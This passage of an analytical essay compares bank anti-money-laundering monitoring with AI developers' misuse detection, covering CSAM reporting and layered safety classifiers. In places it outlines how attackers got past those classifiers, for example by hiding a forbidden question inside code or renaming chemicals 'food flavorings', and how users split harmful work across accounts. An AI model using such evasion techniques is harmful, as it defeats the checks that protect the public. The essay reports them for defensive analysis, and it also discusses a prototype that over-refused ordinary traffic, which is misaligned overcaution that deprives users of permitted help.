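Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994. Prosecutors must still show that a customer knew about the bank's reporting duty and meant to evade it, but they no longer have to show that the customer knew this was a crime. Ginsburg's shopkeeper is therefore guilty, while a shopkeeper with an identical bank statement is innocent if she deposits those sums because her insurance covers only $10,000 in the till.

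### Secret thresholds inside banks

A duty to report anything suspicious is harder to evade than a fixed threshold, because customers cannot work out exactly what will be reported. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes the vagueness of such terms as intentional. But the vagueness also leaves honest customers and cautious bank officers unsure what counts as suspicious, which encourages defensive reporting.

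Numerical thresholds also persist under vague laws, because no bank can afford to examine every transaction. Many banks still use software that raises an alert above a certain sum. They choose these sums themselves, generally below $10,000, and keep them confidential. This protects against evasion only while the sums stay secret, and bank employees have helped launderers before.

Jensen and colleagues devised a test for whether a monitoring threshold has leaked to criminals. If it has, there should be too many transactions just below the threshold and too few just above. The test fits a smooth curve to the transactions further away, uses it to predict how many should fall near the threshold, and compares that with the real count. At Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, the researchers found no sign of a leak in roughly 300,000 transactions of two types. The bank later abolished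 one of the thresholds, and the sizes of the transactions it had applied to did not detectably change.

This is reassuring only about large leaks. In simulations, the test always detected the splitting when criminals split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it missed the splitting entirely in the smaller data set, where that share was 49 transactions. A few well-informed launderers could therefore go unnoticed. The result covers only one bank, and the lead author worked there.

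### Moving to another channel

Offenders can also abandon a channel that the authorities are watching. From August 1996 the Treasury required certain money transmitters in the New York area to report every cash transfer to Colombia of $750 or more, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Anti-Money Laundering Regulations* (1997). FinCEN credited the order with a dramatic fall in drug money sent through these firms and a 400% increase in seizures of drug cash. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing said seizures rose because dealers had been forced to find other ways to get money out of the country, and officers were intercepting it at airports.

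The figures come from the agency that issued the order and wanted to extend the policy. If they are right, displacement helped the police, because a suitcase of cash is easier to seize than a wire transfer. Displacing offenders works if the alternative is riskier or more expensive for them, but it fails if nobody monitors that alternative.

The best recent evidence concerns a move to a less visible channel. In 2009 Caribbean financial centres such as the Cayman Islands and Bermuda began to tighten their rules against money laundering. In *Unintended Consequences of Anti-Money-Laundering Regulations*, Colella, Maskus and Peri (2026) compared US counties that already had many links to these centres with counties that had few. According to RFBerlin's summary of the research, *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, offshore links fell by 3% in the counties that had many, while the number of local businesses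 rose by about 0.6%. Scaled up to the whole country, that is roughly 47,000 extra businesses worth $14 billion. They tended to have few workers, high revenue per worker and a lot of cash trade, as one would expect of front companies. Cash purchases of property also increased.

Nobody observed any of these businesses laundering money, and in CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026), Peri calls the evidence indirect. The exposed counties include coastal areas and big financial centres, which may have recovered from the 2008 financial crisis differently from the rest of the country. But the effect was strongest in drug-trafficking areas, which a general recovery would not obviously explain. I find the evidence for some displacement convincing. However, the study cannot show that displacement cancelled out the benefit of the Caribbean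 rules, because nobody knows how much laundering stopped altogether.

In Colombia, bank deposits similarly fell in municipalities with heavy drug trafficking after a new monitoring system began in 2008, according to *Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Williams, Slutzky and Villamizar-Villegas, 2019). The loss of deposits also affected lending in places with little or no trafficking.

Authorities can respond by watching smaller sums. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. Someone moving $100,000 would need about 500 transactions to stay below that limit, instead of ten. But a $200 limit also catches many ordinary customers. After the order expired, FinCEN raised the limit to $1,000, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against enforcement, as Orrick's *Ninth Circuit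 affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN's reporting order for businesses* (2026) reports.

### Why banks keep old rules

Each trick investigators discover gives banks a reason to add a detection rule. Offenders may then switch to other tricks, but the rule keeps flagging innocent people who match it. Suppose a bank has 100 rules, and each flags 0.1% of harmless customers in a year. If the rules flag people independently, about 9.5% of harmless customers will set off at least one. If half the rules no longer catch any offenders, dropping them would cut that share to about 4.9%. Real rules overlap, so both shares would be lower in practice.

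Dropping a rule is nonetheless risky for the person who approves it. If a launderer later uses the trick the rule was meant to catch, investigators will find a record of the decision to stop looking for it, whereas keeping the rule only takes up staff time. Internal reviews also slow changes to monitoring. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, the Wolfsberg Group complains that several teams review the same monitoring models, so introducing a new one takes months instead of weeks. The group wants banks to drop ineffective detection patterns as quickly as they add new ones, and to stop relying on imprecise "drag net" rules.

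However, there is good reason to be cautious about removing a rule that catches nobody. It may be useless, or it may work so well that criminals no longer try what it detects, and the number of useful alerts is the same in both cases. A bank could find out which by secretly switching the rule off and checking a random sample of the transactions it would have flagged. Secrecy helps because criminals who don't know the rule is gone may continue to avoid triggering it.

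The $10,000 threshold gave criminals a reason to split their cash into smaller deposits, so banks began to look for deposits just below it, and ordinary shopkeepers who made such deposits looked suspicious. In October 2025 a senior Treasury official, John Hurley, called the time and money spent on reporting structuring by legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

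### Seizures from small businesses

Some of those businesses had their bank accounts seized, which was much worse than an unnecessary report. US law allows the government to seize money involved in structuring without charging anyone with a crime, even if the owner earned the money legally. Teams of investigators searched bank reports for suspicious patterns of deposits, and criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then carried out the seizures.

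The IRS's official watchdog examined a random sample of these cases from fiscal years 2012–2014. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) could establish the source of the money in 278 of them:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Money from an illegal source, or used in another crime | 26 |
| Legal money, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Legal money, with no other violation found | 231 |

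In the last group, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Most owners of legal money were businesses that handled a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

Agents usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money, often on the same day and before the owners knew about the seizure. In 54 cases the owners gave a realistic explanation for their deposits, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered it. Only one owner whose money was legal pursued the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

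TIGTA looked only at cases where structuring was the main ground for seizure, so the sample leaves out investigations that began with split deposits and turned into drug cases. The 91% figure is therefore not the share of all structuring alerts that are false. Many of the owners probably had broken the structuring law, so an alert about them was a false positive only if the aim was to find money laundering. The IRS had described the programme as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard it mostly failed.

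Money may have influenced the choice of cases. State and local agencies that helped could claim a share of the proceeds, and they received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases in fiscal 2012–2015. It was quicker and easier to seize money from a shopkeeper who could not afford a long court case than to investigate a drug gang.

The IRS stopped most seizures of legal money in October 2014, the same month the *New York Times* reported on them. Its investigations with civil seizures mainly for structuring, whether of legal or illegal money, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the following year. The U.S. Congress wrote the restriction into law in 2019. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* quotes the main condition for a seizure: the money must come from an illegal source, or the owner must have split it to conceal another crime. Banks could still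 report the same deposits, but a weak report could now do much less damage.

### Banned users who return

AI developers face the same kind of adaptation. A user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, or divide it among several accounts or companies. The developers' threat reports describe all three methods.

In June 2025 OpenAI reported that a Russian-speaking malware developer had split work on one program across a network of ChatGPT accounts. In October 2025 it reported that a Russian influence operation it had exposed a year earlier was now using ChatGPT alongside other companies' models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, with requests that looked routine individually. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and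 more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. Some of these accounts belonged to networks that replaced banned accounts with new ones. The Tumbler Ridge attacker also had a second ChatGPT account.

These reports show that users adapt, but not how often they succeed, because developers can describe only the users they caught. The reports also make ban counts harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, but the number of people behind them could be far smaller.

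A ban may be worthwhile even if the user comes back, because opening new accounts takes time and money. If the user moves to a weaker model instead, their project may become harder. But people can run some open-weight models on their own computers, where no developer sees the conversations. As with the launderers, the value of blocking one method depends on the alternatives available.

### Judging accounts and linked groups

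Banks often cannot tell from one transaction whether a customer is laundering money. Jensen and Iosifidis point out that banks can instead raise alarms about an account or a client, based on all of the customer's activity. AI developers can likewise raise alarms about a user based on all of that user's conversations.

Suppose that one user in 1,000 is misusing a model, and that a classifier flags 5% of that person's messages and 1% of everyone else's. One flag means little. A reviewer could instead wait until an account has at least five flags in 100 messages:

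| | One message | At least five flags in 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alert for a misuser | 5% | 56% |
| Chance of an alert for a harmless user | 1% | 0.34% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 14% |

Combining weak signals produces far fewer false alerts and catches more misuse, without a better classifier. The calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but a novelist working on a murder scene could trigger the same mistake fifty times, so real precision would be lower. Someone should also read an explicit threat at once rather than wait for a pattern.

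If the misuser divides the work among several accounts, each account may never reach five flags. The developer then has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details. This restores the missing context but can also group harmless users by mistake. For example, the accounts of ten harmless colleagues might look linked because they work in the same office. If they send 1,000 messages in total, they can expect ten mistaken flags, and a limit of five would give a 97% chance of an alert about the group. The limit has to rise with the number of messages, and a reviewer should check the link before banning everyone connected by it.

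Monitoring for patterns across messages and accounts also needs more personal data. A developer that judges each message separately could delete it soon afterwards, but one that looks for patterns over months has to keep conversations, or at least their scores, for that long. Linking accounts requires information about devices, payments or networks that users may not expect a chatbot company to analyse. Keeping only the scores, and deleting them after a fixed period, would reduce the intrusion, but reviewers would have less context when judging a case.

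### Sharing signals between developers

Developers cannot see what a user does with another company's model. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was passing technical indicators of the copying campaign to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Some technology companies also exchange signals about child abuse.

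Privacy law limits what AI companies can share with each other. European law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, and US law restricts when communications providers may disclose what their users write. A description of a new kind of fraud, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, raises few problems because it need not identify anyone. A list of banned users is much more dangerous. If one company banned an innocent person by mistake and the others copied the ban, that person could lose access to every major model, much as whole groups of customers have lost their bank accounts.

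Competition law also limits this cooperation, since the companies are rivals. An agreement to refuse the same customers could amount to an illegal boycott, and an exchange about misuse could easily extend to prices or business plans. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. That statement applies much more clearly to malware than to a user who seems to be planning a shooting. The safest arrangement is for each company to treat a shared signal as a reason to investigate, then decide from its own evidence. This would also stop the other companies from automatically repeating one company's false positive.

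Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from civil liability when, under certain conditions, they share information with one another about suspected money laundering. AI developers cannot use that protection. A similar law for them could remove some of the legal uncertainty about sharing information, but it should also give users a way to correct mistakes, because immunity from lawsuits would take away one of the few ways they have to do so.

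### What developers should publish

People need to know the rules, as Ratzlaf's case shows, but those who know the exact threshold can stay below it, as the smurfs did. Developers can avoid part of this conflict by publishing what they prohibit but not how they detect it. Knowing that a company bans help with fraud lets a user follow the rule but gives little help in hiding a violation. Knowing the score at which a classifier raises an alert mainly helps users who want to stay below it.

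Developers therefore have good reason to publish their prohibitions, the possible penalties and the way to appeal, while keeping detection settings secret. But secrecy may lead novelists and security researchers to avoid legitimate questions because they cannot tell what will get them banned, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether a threshold is reasonable. Publishing error rates and letting independent auditors see the settings would help with the second problem.

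Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, since users learn something from every refusal and ban. Developers could borrow the Danish test and look for an unusual number of accounts just below a limit. The test should work best for limits on things users can count, such as requests per day. Users cannot see a classifier's score, so they would find it harder to stop just short of the threshold, and there might be no visible cluster of accounts below it even if the threshold leaked.

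For less serious misuse, a developer could also warn users directly, an option the Treasury decided against in 1989. A message that a conversation is approaching a prohibited use would give an innocent user the chance to explain or stop. If the user carried on, the reviewer would have better evidence of intent than the original conversation provided. The warning would also alert a real offender, so it would be a poor choice where someone's life might be at risk.

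## Child abuse reports from technology companies and AI developers

AI developers in the United States already have one reporting duty that resembles the banks'. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs this clearing house and passes the reports to police forces around the world.

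The duty to report begins when a company has "actual knowledge" of the material, as the law firm Traverse Legal explains in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* The company must then report it as soon as reasonably possible. It does not have to search for such material, partly because a government-ordered search would normally need a warrant. NCMEC treats AI-generated images as reportable too. A company may also report signs that someone is only planning such a crime, but it does not have to, according to PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*.

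A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The limits for smaller companies are $600,000 and $850,000. The law sets no penalty for reporting too much, and section 2258B protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports.

The REPORT Act of 2024 raised the fines to these amounts from $150,000 and $300,000. It also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, and required companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. Online platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the new number a more realistic picture of the crime. This is probably partly right, because companies had little reason to report trafficking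 before the act, but the count doesn't show how much of the rise comes from newly visible crimes and how much from weak reports that companies filed to be safe.

Technology companies have the same incentive to over-report as banks in the crying wolf model, but it is weaker. The law punishes only deliberate failures to report, so a company that misses a case by honest mistake risks much less than a bank would. A company that never looks for abuse material is also safe from this penalty. Traverse Legal points out that a platform that inspects more may have to report more, though the firm does not advise companies to stop inspecting.

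### From 36 million reports to 21 million

The CyberTipline received about 29 million reports in 2021 and 32 million in 2022. The later totals look as if the problem suddenly shrank:

| Year | All reports | Reports tied to generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | 1.5 million |

Much of the fall in 2024 came from a change in counting. NCMEC began to let companies "bundle" reports, so a video shared by thousands of people could be one report instead of thousands. Fight the New Drug, a group that campaigns against pornography, relays NCMEC's warning that the lower total does not mean less harm. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024. On that count, bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million fewer reports, which leaves a real fall of about 7 million. Part of that fall may be because Meta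 began encrypting private messages on Messenger by default in December 2023, which prevents it from scanning them.

Bundling is one of the few ways to reduce the number of reports without missing more offenders, provided that the bundle still lists every account involved. Many of the files companies send are still duplicates. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that fewer than half of the 29.4 million images and only 28% of the 26.3 million videos sent in 2025 were unique. One child's images have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

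NCMEC sorts the reports it receives into "referrals", which usually identify a user and a possible location, and "informational" reports, which contain too little information or concern an image that has gone viral. In 2025 it made more than 18.8 million referrals and classed more than 4.5 million reports as informational. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received, so neither figure gives an exact share of the total. Police could act on a referral, but it need not have led to an arrest or a rescue.

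NCMEC also marked more than 53,000 reports, or about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The rest are not false positives, since possessing the material is a crime even when the abuse happened long ago. But even if every report is accurate, an officer trying to stop ongoing abuse faces a base-rate problem much like the one in money laundering.

### Why officers could not rank the reports

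In April 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published a study of the CyberTipline based on interviews with 66 people at technology companies, police forces, NCMEC and other organisations. The officers' main difficulty was deciding which report to investigate first. Two reports could look equally serious even when one would lead to a child who was being abused and the other to someone who had shared a shocking picture as a bad joke.

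The study attributed much of the problem to information missing from companies' reports. Some reports included little about the suspect, and some companies did not indicate when an image was a viral meme. NCMEC had also been slow to improve its software, partly because it had trouble hiring and keeping engineers.

Automated reporting can also delay investigations. According to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*, US police and NCMEC need a warrant to open a file that no employee of the company has looked at. Getting one can take days or weeks, and an automatic report often lacks the details that a warrant application requires. Skipping human review therefore saves the company staff time but can take up even more police time.

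Some of this has improved. Companies must now keep the evidence longer. In 2025, NCMEC staff labelled 14.6 million files with details such as the child's estimated age and whether the images show violence, and NCMEC's software recognises those files when they arrive again. Officers can sort their queue in a case management tool that NCMEC built with support from Meta and the Justice Department.

The volume of reports is still daunting. About 1.9 million reports in 2025 were each linked to a particular US state. If they were divided evenly among the country's 61 task forces on internet crimes against children, each would receive about 600 a week. More than 10% of the technology companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to locate the offence. Better labels cannot help much with those, because no local police force receives them.

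### Meta's "junk" tips

In February 2026 investigators complained that Meta was sending them "junk" tips. Meta is by far the largest source, with nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of the total. A few weeks later Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC about poor reports, and in April he opened an inquiry into Meta and seven other companies. The eight companies had sent more than 17 million reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*.

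NCMEC's answers, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, partly support the complaint. NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking, and police could not pursue many of these. It also said that Meta had failed to deal with false positives from a detection tool called the "adult classifier".

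The 1.2 million reports are only about a ninth of Meta's total, so they do not show that most of its reports are junk. But they are concentrated in enticement and trafficking, which the REPORT Act had just made it compulsory to report. The CyberTipline received about 1.5 million reports in those categories in 2025. If NCMEC counted both figures in the same way, roughly four in five of those reports came from Meta and had quality problems.

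A new duty could have this effect even if companies had no defensive motive. Software can match a known image against a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, and the match is nearly always right. No such list exists for conversations, so to find an adult who is grooming a child, a company has to judge what people mean, often without being sure how old they are. AI developers face the same difficulty with most kinds of misuse. Meta's experience with enticement is therefore probably a better guide to what they will face than its experience with known images.

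Meta and the other seven companies replied to Grassley by describing how they were improving their reports. In August 2026 NCMEC told the senator that each had taken "substantive measures" as a direct result of the inquiry, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. NCMEC is well placed to judge, since it reads the reports, but its statement doesn't establish whether the task forces now receive fewer useless tips. The best evidence of that would be the share of Meta's reports that the task forces close without investigating.

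### Reports tied to generative AI

Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, but most of that increase came from one company's scans of its training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks the 2025 figure down:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, material in training data | 1.1 million |
| Other reports of material in training data | Over 12,000 |
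| Users who used AI to alter or engage with an abusive file, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate material | Over 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | Over 133,000 |

The rows add up to slightly less than 1.5 million reports. NCMEC has also given a total of more than 400,000 excluding Amazon's reports, and AI's role is unclear in more than 200,000 of those. By either count, Amazon sent nearly three-quarters of the reports. Without Amazon's reports, the increase over 2024 is still about sixfold.

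The more alarming comparison, from 4,700 reports in 2023 to over 400,000 in 2025, appears in an index by Childlight, a research institute on child safety. Childlight warns that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-made abuse images (EconoTimes, *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*, 2026). The table supports this warning, since only about 7,000 reports clearly concern people who had made or kept such images. The largest group of users is the 145,000 in the third row, and many of them may have uploaded an existing picture to an AI service. Doing so is a serious crime, but the same person might have uploaded the picture to a social network a few years earlier.

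Reports from AI developers have grown just as fast. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. xAI sent over 135,000 in 2025. In a letter that the committee released in June, xAI (2026) wrote that it had already sent over 127,000 in 2026 when it answered Grassley's inquiry. NCMEC has not yet published a total for 2026, but xAI was reporting at least roughly twice as fast as in 2025.

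These increases are weak evidence of how many offenders use AI. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users over the period, and a company that starts to scan uploads will find material that was there before. OpenAI reports requests for abusive material as well as uploads, so its count covers more behaviour than a count of images would.

According to NCMEC, police could use none of Amazon's reports, which leaves at most about 400,000 usable reports of the 1.5 million. The true number is lower, because other companies also sent reports without a location. NCMEC listed twelve companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the location in more than half of them. Four of the twelve build AI models or products: Amazon AI Services, xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and the image-generation company Invoke AI. xAI made at least 67,000 reports that NCMEC could not send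 to a local police force.

Developers also seldom tell NCMEC which images are artificial. From 2023 to 2025, its staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000, although the reporting form has had a box for this since October 2023. An officer who doesn't know that a picture is synthetic may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist. Reports labeled as AI-generated can still involve real children, however. NCMEC knows of more than 275 real victims of AI-made material, and in many of those cases the offender had direct access to the child.

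### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

AI developers train their models on enormous collections of images and text, some of which contain abuse material. Developers are right to remove this material before training, which keeps it out of the model. A developer that finds such a file has actual knowledge of it, which triggers the duty to report.

Amazon's reports identified no suspects or locations (The Washington Times, 2026), so police could use none of them. They made up about 5% of all reports the CyberTipline received that year, and perhaps half of the company reports that NCMEC could not link to a location.

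This failure is different from a false positive, because Amazon's reports would have been useless even if every file had been real abuse material. A report about a chatbot user can include an email address and the internet address from which the user uploaded the file. But a file in a training set isn't linked to a user, the developer probably doesn't know who put it online, and the copy in the data set may be years old.

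The most useful detail a developer can add to a report is the web address where it found the file. NCMEC can then ask the host to remove the file. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average. Developers therefore have good reason to record each file's source when they collect it, since they may be unable to trace the source later.

Reports from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr had improved by early 2026, and NCMEC says that more of them now lead to police referrals or removal requests. NCMEC reads the reports, tells companies when theirs consistently lack substance, and publicly names the worst. xAI describes a "continuous, collaborative feedback loop" with NCMEC. Banks rarely get feedback this specific. Public criticism and a Senate inquiry came in the same months, so it's unclear how much the feedback would have achieved alone. Both the feedback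 and the outside pressure depended on NCMEC keeping track of which company sent which useless reports.

For abuse material found in training data, one yearly file might work better than separate reports. A developer could list all the hashes and web addresses in the file, and NCMEC could check them against what it already has. Police would lose nothing they now use, and a million reports would no longer distort the count of crimes involving AI.

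### OpenAI's new classifier

Hash matching detects only known images. To detect new ones, OpenAI has used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier, which it had trained and tested with NCMEC's help, and offered it free to organisations it approves.

*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool (1/0.52 ≈ 1.92).

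The effect on false flags depends on how good the old tool was. Suppose it flagged 10,000 images, so that the new one flags 5,200:

| Old precision (invented) | New precision | False flags, old tool | False flags, new tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6% | 9,500 | 4,700 | 51% |
| 20% | 38% | 8,000 | 3,200 | 60% |
| 40% | 77% | 6,000 | 1,200 | 80% |

The new tool finds about as many abusive images as the old one with only 52% as many flags, so at least about half of what the old tool flagged must have been harmless.

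OpenAI's result is better than raising the old tool's threshold would have achieved, because the number of abusive images found stayed roughly constant. It also spares the reviewers who have to look at these images a good deal of distressing work. It may help the police less, because if OpenAI's staff already removed the false flags before reporting, the CyberTipline will receive about as many reports as before. The police would gain more if companies that have been sending flags without checking them made a similar improvement.

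Three companies that tested the classifier reported results, which measure different things:

- The AI media platform fal said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is a precision, but only for the flags that the classifier was surest about.
- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Precision could be higher than 25% if the company does not ban everyone whose flag is correct.
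- SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a detection rate, so it gives no information about false flags.

Even the 25% compares well with the banks in the 2018 survey, which filed one report for every 25 alerts, or 4%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because an abusive picture can usually be recognised from the picture alone, while a criminal payment looks like any other payment.

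OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was trained and how well it works. Such openness is rare in this field, and it revealed a serious weakness. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, but 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the signal would miss abusive images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often as those of children in the other groups. An overall count of abusive images found can hide such a gap.

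Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. No other maker of such classifiers publishes them, so nobody can tell how the rival tools compare. Their argument also applies to banks' monitoring software. A company that fears criticism will keep its error rates secret, and its customers then have to choose a threshold without knowing what it will miss.

To get the classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes a free tool, Coop, that does both. The condition is sensible because a free, easy-to-use classifier could otherwise have led hundreds of small companies to send NCMEC whatever it flagged.

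### Warnings and shared signals

ChatGPT now also interrupts users who try to find abusive material. It warns them of the consequences, directs them to help, removes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. This graded response could keep some weak cases from reaching the police, but the law still requires the company to file a report when a user uploads actual abuse material.

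OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, in which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. A signal might be an email address or a code word that offenders use, and the company that receives one is supposed to investigate for itself before acting. Sharing signals helps companies detect offenders who meet a child on one service and move the conversation to another, when neither company alone sees enough to be suspicious. It also raises the base rate of offenders among the accounts a company examines, much as a list of suspects does for a bank.

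Some people who write to chatbots about child abuse are victims of it. A child describing what an adult did may use many of the same words as an offender, but warning the child and then suspending the account would be a terrible response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

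## Classifiers, account bans and mistaken flags at AI developers

Reports to the authorities are a small part of what misuse monitoring produces. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports and banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 750 bans for every report, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Monitoring mistakes usually affect users, who get a worse answer or lose an account.

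Developers screen especially carefully for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. At Anthropic the process runs roughly like this:

1. A cheap check examines every exchange while the model is still writing its answer.
2. A stronger, more expensive classifier examines only the exchanges that the first check flags.
3. If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the answer or, with the newest models, passes the request to a weaker model.
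4. Other software looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and staff may review the account.
5. The company can warn the user or suspend or ban the account, and a banned user can appeal.

The first three steps need no human reviewer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also screens biology in two tiers. OpenAI's first tier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get round the safeguards. A topic filter is simpler, but it sends all biology conversations, including students' homework, to the second tier.

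### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

The most detailed public error rates come from Anthropic researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The list allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model to write examples of both kinds, translated and disguised them with software, and trained one classifier on users' requests and another on the model's answers.

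They then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it.

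An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Comparing the 0.38 figure with the prototype's 44% overstates the improvement, because the new constitution covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase also represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

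Attackers later found two weaknesses. They could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model call chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer looked harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together, then made it cheaper in two steps:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
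|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last row is a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In December 2025 the researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. That volume would have overwhelmed human reviewers.

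The two stages need to make different mistakes, and there is also some evidence that they do. The scores of the probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. Among the versions in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The main improvement since the first version was in the cost of the classifiers, which fell to about 1% of the cost of running the model.

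The evidence that the last system is the hardest to break is also thin. If it were no better than the one in the first row, there would still have been about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one serious jailbreak. The evidence for the new approach as a whole is stronger, since the three later systems together had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

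The 0.05% is a share of all queries, harmful or not, so mistaken refusals can't exceed one query in 2,000, which is very good for ordinary users. But the figure doesn't measure precision, because the refused queries could be mostly harmful or almost all harmless.

### Claude's checks on its own conversations

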